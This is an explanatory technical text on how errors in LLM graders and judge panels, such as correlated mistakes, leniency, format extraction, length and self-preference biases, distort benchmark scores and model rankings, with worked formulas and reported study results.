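If the errors of any two graders on a panel have correlation r, the average verdict of n graders varies by chance as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent graders. Nine graders with r = 0.2 are therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.2) ≈ 3.5 independent ones.

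| Average error correlation | 3 graders | 9 graders | 100 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

However many graders the evaluator adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as true. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the panel was right on about 94%. On three other datasets, the best single model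 beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though an evaluator needs human labels to identify that model.

Rewording the prompt or reordering the labels barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason first raised it to 0.456. Some of the shared errors may come from models reading ambiguous sentences the same way, since at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 items. But even on those items, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent graders.

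The effective number of graders describes how much an average varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose three graders each err on 10% of responses, and the correlation between the errors of every pair is 0.4. The majority is wrong on 4.6% of responses if every shared error is common to all three graders, but on 13.8% if no error is shared by more than two. The second rate is worse than that of any single grader, so adding graders can make the result less accurate. In Kohli's panel, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other members, raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

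### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

Majority voting gives a careless grader the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for weighting graders without knowing any true labels. Their model assumes that each response has a true label and that each grader has its own sensitivity and specificity. The method starts with a guess at the labels, uses it to estimate each grader's error rates, and then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

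Suppose graders A, B and C mark 100 responses. The table groups the responses by which graders accepted them and shows the estimated probability that a response in each group is correct.

| Accepted by | Responses | Majority verdict | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | correct | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| A and one other (5 with B, 5 with C) | 10 | correct | 97.7% | 98.4% |
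| B and C only | 10 | correct | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| A only | 2 | incorrect | 13% | 16% |
| B only or C only (1 each) | 2 | incorrect | 41% | 51% |
| Nobody | 16 | incorrect | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Round 1 takes the majority verdicts as true, so 80 responses count as correct. Grader A accepts 70 of them and rejects 18 of the other 20, for a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.90. B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.9375 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose only B and C accept a response. The probability that a response is correct and gets these verdicts is 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.9375² = 0.0879, and the probability that it is incorrect and gets them is 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.00045. The response is therefore correct with probability 0.0879/(0.0879 + 0.00045) = 99.5%.

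Round 2 recalculates the error rates, weighting each response by these probabilities. B and C now look slightly better at rejecting wrong responses, with a specificity of 0.96. As a result, a response that only B accepts is slightly more likely to be correct than not, although two of the three graders reject it.

Multiplying the graders' probabilities together is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. Suppose instead that B and C both accept the same plausible mistake, so that the ten responses only they accept are all wrong, and that the majority is right about the other 90. Then A is the best grader. It accepted all 70 correct responses and rejected 28 of the 30 incorrect ones, while B and C each rejected only 19. The votes in the table are the same, so the method still gives the ten wrong responses a 99.7% chance of being correct. It ranks A last and estimates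 the accuracy of the model under test at 81%, when it is actually 70%.

With three graders, the evaluator usually can't detect this from the votes. Their two possible verdicts produce eight patterns, whose shares supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns to fit to them: two rates per grader and the share of correct responses. It will therefore usually fit well whether or not the errors are independent. With four or more graders, a poor fit can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that if models' errors can depend on each other in any way, their votes give only a range of possible values for the quantities the method estimates. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adds that the method can't tell which of its two groups contains the correct responses, so the paper's implementation decides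 by agreement with the majority vote.

In practice the method has helped little. On Kohli's main dataset it scored 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote, and elsewhere it gained at most 0.8 points. Weighting the graders by their accuracy on human labels gained at most 0.2 points. Human labels may be more useful for adjusting the outputs of the whole panel. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when labels are limited, this usually works better than using them to select the most accurate graders. Another weakness of Dawid and Skene's model, which *AGORA* (2026) addresses, is that it sorts responses into fixed classes even though quality may vary continuously.

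### How far models' mistakes overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same developer chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

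Wrong answer keys probably exaggerate this trend. If 3% of the keys are wrong and two models each have a recorded error rate of 10%, up to 30% of each model's recorded errors could be right answers marked wrong, and the models agree on those. For models with a recorded error rate of 40%, the share is at most 7.5%. But wrong keys can't explain all of the overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested fifteen open models on judging claims as true or false. On a curated set of simple statements with almost no labelling errors, the correlation between two models' errors was still 0.28.

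For someone grading responses, the costly overlap is two graders accepting the same wrong response. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of wrong responses that each accepts, so that each *p* is 1 minus the grader's specificity. If *r* is the correlation between these errors, both graders accept a share

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of the wrong responses. Two graders that each accept 20% of them would both accept 4% if they erred independently, and 9.8% if r = 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues call this false agreement.

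Overlapping mistakes also affect which models a panel favours. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without reference answers. Each grader gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Voting wouldn't remove this bias from a panel of similar models, because they would share it.

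### Choosing graders from different families

Evaluators often try to make a panel independent by using models from different developers. This somewhat lowers the correlation between the graders' errors. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the example above, that change would reduce false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each grader's error rate from 20% to 17% would reduce it slightly more, to 8.0%. The measured difference in false agreement was smaller, with 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, false agreement was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

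In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors combined models from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the panel's effective number of independent graders fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the strongest models tended to fail on the same hard items.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 300 claims with fixed evidence. In its procedure, some model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, an auditor model judges what each quotation establishes, and a program derives a verdict or abstains. The study replaced a 27-billion-parameter Qwen auditor with a Gemma model of similar size. If the Gemma auditor had been more independent, it should have done better on the claims that the Qwen model got wrong when judging alone.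 On those claims, 32 of the 59 verdicts reached with the Gemma auditor were wrong, compared with 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the models judged the claims alone, the large Qwen model's errors overlapped more with the Gemma model's (0.78, where 0 means no more overlap than accuracy predicts) than with those of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.52). Both larger models often declined to decide where the small one gave a verdict. The procedure's verdicts overlapped least with the large Qwen model's when the small Qwen model was the auditor. An evaluator who wants varied graders would do better to measure their errors on a labelled sample than to choose models from different developers.

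Asking one model several times can also help a little. The small Qwen model judged 186 claims correctly in a single run, and 196 by majority vote over five runs with the evidence in a different order each time.

### Errors that come from shared instructions

Graders on a panel usually receive the same prompt, reference answer and extracted text, so a fault in any of these can mislead every grader. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) measured this on 15,600 annual reports of American companies. Four models looked for debt covenants that state a number, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun then changed whether all four models had to count loan agreements attached to a report as part of it. Counting them raised the share of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed the rate at which any two models disagreed by at most 0.3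 points.

Disagreement stayed nearly flat because only errors specific to each model can make two verdicts differ. Each verdict combines the true label, an error that every model shares and an error specific to that model. Comparing two verdicts cancels the first two, so a rule that changes all the verdicts together does not affect agreement.

To find the shared errors, Gun had two stronger models read 420 of the reports in full and settled their few disagreements by hand. An estimated 5% of the reports that all four models had marked negative did state a qualifying covenant. The sample contained 16 such misses, and Gun traced each one to a rule that applied to all four models. In five, the passage was outside the text selected for the models. In eight, the prompt didn't ask for that kind of clause. In two, the report stated the limit as a formula, which the pipeline didn't count as a number.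 In the last, all four models found the covenant, but a quotation check rejected their answers because the sentence ran across a page break. The 5% estimate uses a broad definition of a covenant, and a narrower one lowers it to about 1%. The labels also come mostly from the two stronger models, which could share errors of their own.

Dawid and Skene's method, applied to the same votes, gave each unanimous negative a probability below 0.0001 of being wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar failure when they used the method to estimate the maximum overlap between two graders' errors, which is the number of responses the more accurate grader gets wrong. On a set of film reviews, the measured overlap exceeded the estimated maximum for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

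### When most graders are too lenient

Majority voting strengthens a bias that the graders share. If three graders each catch 25% of wrong responses and err independently, their majority catches only 16%. If one rejection is enough to reject a response, the panel catches 58%, but it also rejects more correct responses. Under this rule, three graders with a sensitivity of 0.96 each accept 88% of correct responses together.

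The National University of Singapore study *Beyond Consensus* tested such vetoes on a panel with this bias. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and each then judged the feedback of all fourteen. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers had human labels for the feedback from six of the models. For each of the six, they measured the difference between each method's estimate of the share of feedback that was valid and the share based on the human labels.

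| Method | Use of human labels | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate single grader | none | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | none | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, missing verdicts repaired | none | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four graders, missing verdicts repaired | to choose the threshold | 2.8 |
| Regression | none | 15.8 |
| Regression | five of the six models | 1.2 |

Nearly 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. The majority rule required eight acceptances, so each of these verdicts counted against the feedback. Repairing them improved the estimate far more than voting had. The veto was much less sensitive to missing or unreadable verdicts.

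These errors look small partly because the six models were so similar. Their true shares of valid feedback ran from 86.5% to 95.4%, so reporting 91% for every model, without running a grader, would have been off by at most 4.5 points. The veto caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for the majority vote. Its scores were accurate because the invalid feedback it accepted roughly balanced the valid feedback it rejected. It accepted 95.5% of valid feedback, so a model whose feedback is valid 92.5% of the time would score 93.5%. At the same rates, a model whose feedback is valid only 70% of the time would score about 88%. No voting rule could have caught the 26% of invalid feedback that every grader missed. If fourteen graders each caught 20% of invalid feedback independently, all of them would miss only about 4% of it.

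The regression doesn't combine votes. If a model's feedback is valid with probability *g*, a grader with sensitivity *s* and specificity *t* accepts a share

gs + (1 − g)(1 − t)

of it. The researchers had 196 observed acceptance rates, one for each pair of model and grader. They looked for the 42 values of *g*, *s* and *t* that best fit these rates while staying close to the human-labelled values. Because this equation uses each grader's acceptance rate separately, it holds even if the graders' errors overlap. It does assume that a grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model it judges. Without human labels to anchor it, the regression reproduced the graders' leniency. The 1.2 points is an average over the six ways of leaving one model out for testing, so it isn't strictly comparable with the veto's 2.8, the largest error among six models.

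### What a panel's agreement and disagreement show

When two graders give opposite yes-or-no verdicts under the same criterion, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of responses, their error rates must add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them errs on 6% or more. This bound requires no labels and does not assume that the graders err independently.

Disagreement also shows which items people should check. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 items on which all nine models agreed, and on 63.1% of the other 681. Sometimes graders disagree because the criterion is unclear. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had four models judge whether a chatbot had taken a side in 300 conversations. Any two disagreed on 10–22% of them, mostly where the chatbot's position was borderline, so a clearer criterion would help more there than a fifth judge.

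Agreement shows that graders apply their instructions in the same way, but it is evidence that their verdict is right only to the extent that their errors are independent, which varies with the questions. When twelve models unanimously rejected the answer key for an MMLU question, they were nearly always right. But Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9% of the items they agreed on, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. If people had reviewed every item on which Kohli's models disagreed, they would have checked 68% of the items and found about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but missed the 29 on which the models were unanimous.

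An evaluator can find some of the errors that graders share, without labels, by asking the graders about pairs of claims where exactly one is true. For example, Gorbett and colleagues pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that 61 is larger. If two graders both accept both claims, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a shared error when the graders accept the false claim and reject the true one.

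To find the remaining errors, people must label a random sample of the cases where the panel was unanimous. They need to see the full response, not just what the panel saw, as Gun's readers saw the full reports.

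## What grader error does to accuracy and to comparisons between models

The final verdicts from a single grader or a panel have a sensitivity and a specificity. These two rates and the model's true accuracy determine the expected score.

### From true accuracy to raw score

The responses a grader accepts are the correct ones it recognises and the wrong ones it lets through. For a model with true accuracy *a*, the two cells in the "accepts" row of the two-by-two table add up to

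raw score = sensitivity × a + (1 − specificity) × (1 − a).

Youden's J equals sensitivity − (1 − specificity), so collecting the terms in *a* gives

raw score = (1 − specificity) + J × a.

For the example grader, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, the raw score is 0.15 + 0.80a.

| True accuracy | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Raw score | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
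| 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% | +15 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 7.5% | 55% | +5 |
| 75% | 71.25% | 3.75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.75% | 91% | −4 |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 95% | −5 |

The raw score is right only when the model is 75% accurate. If such a model answers 2,000 questions, the grader wrongly rejects 75 of the 1,500 correct responses and wrongly accepts 75 of the 500 incorrect ones, so the mistakes cancel. In general, this break-even point is

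(1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)].

Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high for models below the break-even point and too low for models above it. That point depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. The grader in their illustration, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, also breaks even at 75% but gives a 95% accurate model a score of 87%. Even a grader that accepted three-quarters of responses at random would give a 75% accurate model the right score, so a correct total is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

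Strict graders have a low break-even point. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, compared a model-based grader with human graders on GPT-4o's answers. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the grader accepted 62.1%. The grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers, for example when they were true but not specific enough, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. These figures give a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of about 0.97 and a break-even point of about 18%. If these rates held for other models, the grader would understate the accuracy of every model that is right more than 18% of the time, and a perfect model would score 85%.

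A perfect model's expected score equals the grader's sensitivity, because all of the model's responses are correct. On a test graded by the example grader, scores would level off near 95%. A developer could easily conclude that the remaining 5% of questions were faulty or impossibly hard, even though models had answered them correctly.

The formula also implies that differences in accuracy appear smaller in the raw score. When true accuracy rises by ten points, the raw score rises by 10J points, which is eight points for the example grader. The Mixtral grader that Bi and colleagues tested without a reference answer had a J of about 0.10, so its raw score would rise by about one point.

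The shrinkage is easiest to overlook when developers report progress as a fall in the error rate. Subtracting both sides of the formula from 1 gives

recorded error rate = (1 − sensitivity) + J × true error rate.

With the example grader, halving the true error rate from 10% to 5% lowers the recorded rate by less than a third, from 13% to 9%. Halving the true rate from 2% to 1% lowers the recorded rate only from 6.6% to 5.8%. At a true error rate of 1%, about 85% of the recorded errors are correct responses that the grader rejected.

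Adding test items doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the example grader marks responses from a model that is right 95% of the time. With 100 items, a typical 95% confidence interval for the score is 85.4% to 96.6%, which includes the true accuracy. With 1,000 items it is 89.2% to 92.8%, and with 10,000 it is 90.4% to 91.6%. As the test grows, the interval narrows around 91% instead of the true 95%. To measure the bias, the evaluator needs better labels for some of the responses.

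### Equal and unequal error rates

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the constant term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

difference in raw scores = J × difference in true accuracy.

The better model still scores higher on average as long as J is above zero. Collot and colleagues call such a grader a linear filter because it multiplies every difference by the same factor. Grader error makes the gap smaller and so harder to distinguish from chance, but extra test items help. For two models that are each right about 95% of the time, detecting the same true difference takes roughly 2.7 times as many items with the example grader as with a perfect one, if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

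Collot and colleagues note that their analysis assumes a judge's error rates are the same for every model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which studies how well offline tests predict the effect of a product change, likewise distinguishes a judge that is equally accurate on the old and new versions from one that isn't. The evaluator can recover the true difference by dividing the measured difference by a single factor only if the judge is equally accurate on both versions.

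Differential error can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and the grader's specificity is 0.85 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for model A and 0.88 for model B, perhaps because B phrases its answers unusually. Model A scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 79%, and model B scores 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 73.4%. Model B would have to be right 87.7% of the time to match model A's score, so if its true accuracy is between 80% and 87.7%, it is the better model but has the lower expected score.

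Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. The grader's bias on one group of responses is

(1 − specificity)(1 − a) − (1 − sensitivity)a,

and the measured difference between two groups is off by the difference between their biases. In the example, the biases are −1.0 points for model A and −6.6 for model B, which produces the 5.6-point gap. Epidemiologists have known this result since the 1950s, from diagnostic tests that err at different rates in different groups of patients.

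In the formula, the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers is weighted by *a*, and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones is weighted by 1 − *a*. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a one-point change in the grader's sensitivity moves the score by 0.9 points, while a one-point change in its specificity moves it by 0.1. An evaluator comparing two strong models should therefore check mainly whether the grader rejects one model's correct answers more often than the other's.

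Crayton tested whether a good overall validation result rules out differential error, in a study that compared prompts instead of models. Six models answered 180 questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and some follow-up messages pressed them to be confident. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with a separate rater on 92.4%, but the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With 48 responses per prompt, chance could account for that spread, so Crayton also compared prompts on 300 matched pairs of model and question. By the scorer's labels, a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral message. By the rater's labels, the increase was only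 2.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons kept their direction under the rater's labels, though one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0. The rater was also a model, Mistral Large 3, so its labels can be wrong too, but labels from a second model, made by another developer, also put the first effect at 2.3 points.

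Grader error can be a worse problem when comparing models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a judge whose J on biology questions from MMLU-Pro was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Both the judge's raw scores and one way of correcting them put the less accurate model ahead.

### Where the answer is written

A program that looks for an answer in a fixed place has a higher sensitivity for models that write it there. If training changes where a model writes its answers, its score can therefore rise even if the answers are no better. After reinforcement learning on maths problems that a program can check, models often score higher on multiple-choice tests in other subjects, and developers take this as a sign that the training has general benefits.

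*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of such gains comes from formatting. The study scored the same outputs twice, using publicly released models from before and after this kind of training. The first scoring used extraction programs copied from public repositories, and most of these programs look first for a letter in a marked box. The second used a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text. On a question about a runner's average speed, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put B in a box, so a program that reads only boxes marked only the trained model correct.

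On three tests outside mathematics, the public programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points for four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Lyu's program measured a gain of 4.0 points on the same outputs, so about 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. Using language models to read a sample of the full responses gave an estimate of 77%, and the share was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box. On free-form maths problems, where both versions boxed nearly every answer, the programs that read only boxes gave almost the same result as Lyu's.

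These percentages don't apply directly to published results, because Lyu chose which programs to run on which tests, and the programs' developers don't use some of those pairings. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. But the choice of program matters. For the same pair of models, test and prompt, the largest and smallest gains that the public programs reported differed by a median of 15 points.

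Training can also change where a model puts its answer, which can cause a grader to miss it. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) trained models to solve maths problems with images and checked its scoring program against about 340 responses read by hand. The program's errors lowered each trained model's score by a different amount. One model's score appeared to collapse to 6.9% on one test because the program failed to parse its answers, which began with "Final answer:".

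MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, has used two safeguards against grader error. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when its program couldn't parse an answer, it asked the model to restate it in the right format. People also reviewed every answer on which the program and a model-based judge disagreed, fewer than 1% of answers. Since August 2026, MathArena has used a model-based parser instead.

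A capable model-based grader adds little error when the answers are simple. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which presents a set of exam questions with known human error rates, used GPT-5 to compare each response with the stored answer. On questions with whole-number answers, GPT-5 agreed with a rule-based program on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. It was more lenient than the program on 0.50% and stricter on 0.19%. But this comparison covers only the 74% of responses to these questions in which the program could find a final answer. The other 26% are the most likely to have an unusual format.

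### Long answers

Several experiments have found that model-based judges favour longer responses even when the extra text adds nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other. Three of the judges tended to prefer the padded version. The same three picked a complete response over a truncated one in 88–100% of cases, so their choices reflected quality as well as length.

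A grader can favour either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models chose a correct solution to a school maths problem over an incorrect one, before and after the correct solution was rewritten to be at least two or three times longer. One reward model chose the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was long. The other four chose it less often after the rewrite, and for one of them the rate fell from 81% to 56%. So even if an evaluator knows which of two models writes longer answers, they can't assume which one a given grader will favour.

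A grader's length bias distorts a comparison between models only if their answers differ in length. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every model it tested as a judge of spoken responses preferred longer responses. The judges' rankings still had a correlation above 0.9 with the reference ranking, partly because no system consistently gave longer responses than the others.

In all three studies, judges chose between two responses. Length probably affects grades less when the grader sees only a short extracted answer than when it reads the whole response without a reference.

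### The grader's own family

A judge may give higher marks to a related model because the judge is biased or because that model's responses are better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) separates the two by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a test that code must pass. For each of twelve judges, it measures how often the judge marks a failed requirement as met in its own responses, and divides that rate by the judge's rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

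On the code tests, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, but its few mistakes strongly favoured its own code. On the simpler writing instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, though few of these were statistically distinguishable from 1. Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on HealthBench, the medical benchmark. No program can check its requirements, so they used a majority vote of five models as the reference. Favouritism shifted scores there by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overestimated itself by about 4 points compared with the panel, while Llama 4 Maverick graded its own responses more harshly than those of unrelated models.

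This bias lowers the grader's specificity, so it raises the scores of weak models most, because they give more incorrect answers. Suppose the example grader wrongly accepts 22.5% of a related model's incorrect answers instead of the usual 15%. The model's score rises by 1.5 points if it is right 80% of the time, but by less than 0.4 points if it is right 95% of the time.

A judge that has no reference answer can give related models inflated scores even without recognising their style. Kim and colleagues scored models by whether their multiple-choice answers matched a judge model's own. When the judge is wrong, a model gains a point for making the same mistake and loses one for answering correctly. Every judge in the study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A perfect model's score would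 only equal the judge's own accuracy, so a new model that is better than all the available judges would look worse than it is.

Not all graders favour models from their own family. After adjusting for response quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, looked for the same bias in its three judges and found no strong pattern. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias for the particular grader and models. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes doing this with a single statistical analysis that estimates the models' scores together with the effects of factors such as length and family.

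### Hard problems and Omni-MATH-2

A grader that treats all models the same way can still have a different sensitivity for each, because models differ in how many hard problems they solve. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of correct answers to easy problems and 80% of correct answers to hard ones. If three-quarters of a weak model's correct answers are to easy problems, the grader's sensitivity for that model is 93.5%. A stronger model solves more of the hard problems. If only half of its correct answers are to easy ones, the sensitivity is 89%, so the grader rejects a larger share of the stronger model's correct answers.

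*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) found that, on two collections of short answers, the accuracy of language-model graders fell steadily as responses got harder to grade, and fell much faster for some graders than for others. Some of the decline follows from the method, because the study inferred each response's difficulty from how well the graders graded it.

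The most detailed evidence comes from Omni-MATH-2, the cleaned version of Omni-MATH that Ballon and colleagues released in January 2026. A mathematician read every problem statement twice. The team edited 647 of the 4,428 problems and set aside 247 that required a proof or an estimate, involved an image or were otherwise unsuitable. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini then graded five models' answers to the remaining 4,181. The last three columns of the table give Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in points.

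| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference, all problems | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | +0.1 | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | −1.1 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | −6.5 | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | −5.5 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −6.7 |

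Kimi K2 Thinking leads Gemini 3 Pro by 3.6 points when Omni-Judge grades the answers, but trails it by 3.1 points when GPT-5 mini does. The order would have stayed the same if the two judges' scores had differed only by a constant and a common factor. But on the hardest problems, Omni-Judge was much stricter than GPT-5 mini with three of the models and more lenient with the other two.

The gaps also depend on the subject. Omni-Judge scored the models 3.0 to 11.7 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the 203 calculus problems, and 1.1 to 5.6 points lower in geometry. In discrete mathematics, it scored Gemini 3 Pro 6.2 points lower but Kimi K2 Thinking 3.2 points higher. A benchmark with a different mix of subjects could therefore rank the same models differently, even with the same judges.

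Two judges can give a model similar overall scores while disagreeing on many individual answers. Omni-Judge's and GPT-5 mini's overall scores for GPT-5 differ by about one point, yet the two judges disagreed on 338 of its answers, or 8%. These figures imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

In 14 of the 100 disputes that the two mathematicians examined, the stored answer or the problem was faulty. Excluding errors caused by these faults, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 disputes and GPT-5 mini in three, which gives the 96.4% mentioned in the first section. In most of its errors, Omni-Judge treated equal expressions as different. For one problem, the reference answer was an unsimplified sum, which GPT-5 had correctly simplified to n(n+1)/3 rounded up. Even the mathematicians found this equality hard to verify, and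 they confirmed it with help from several models, including GPT-5.

The audit is strong evidence against Omni-Judge, but it covers only disputes over GPT-5's answers. The change of leader depends on Gemini 3 Pro's answers, which the mathematicians didn't check in this way. Omni-Judge probably made the same kind of mistake on those answers, since it failed to recognise equivalent expressions so often. A bias towards OpenAI's models in GPT-5 mini's grading can't easily explain the change, because the model that gained most came from Google, and GPT-5 fell from second place to third.

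An audit of disputes also can't reveal mistakes that both judges make. These were common on the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside. On 28 of them, including the perimeter problem described earlier, GPT-5 correctly pointed out that it lacked the necessary information, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses incorrect and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect. On problems that asked for an estimate, the judges agreed 88% of the time, but both often rejected estimates that would have earned high marks in the contest. The cleaned set excludes these problems but may still contain other shared errors, particularly where the stored answer is wrong, because Ballon and colleagues didn't systematically check the stored answers.

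### Swapping the judge

An evaluator without human labels might repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this on 4,000 comparisons of responses from nine systems, taken from Chatbot Arena, where users see two anonymous responses to their request and vote for the better one. Five judges from three companies chose the better response in each comparison twice, once with each response shown first. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting these verdicts, but they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

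They had predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems much as the voters did. They measured the similarity of rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They expected a median above 0.8 but found a median of 0.67.

| Judge | Agreement with votes (κ) | Kendall's τ | Pairs of systems in a different order (of 36) | Extra preference for own company's systems (points) |
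|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | +19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | +17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | −4 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | – |

The last column compares how much each judge favours its own company's systems with how much it favours other companies' systems, both relative to the voters. Three judges favoured their own company's systems, while Haiku favoured other companies' systems. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

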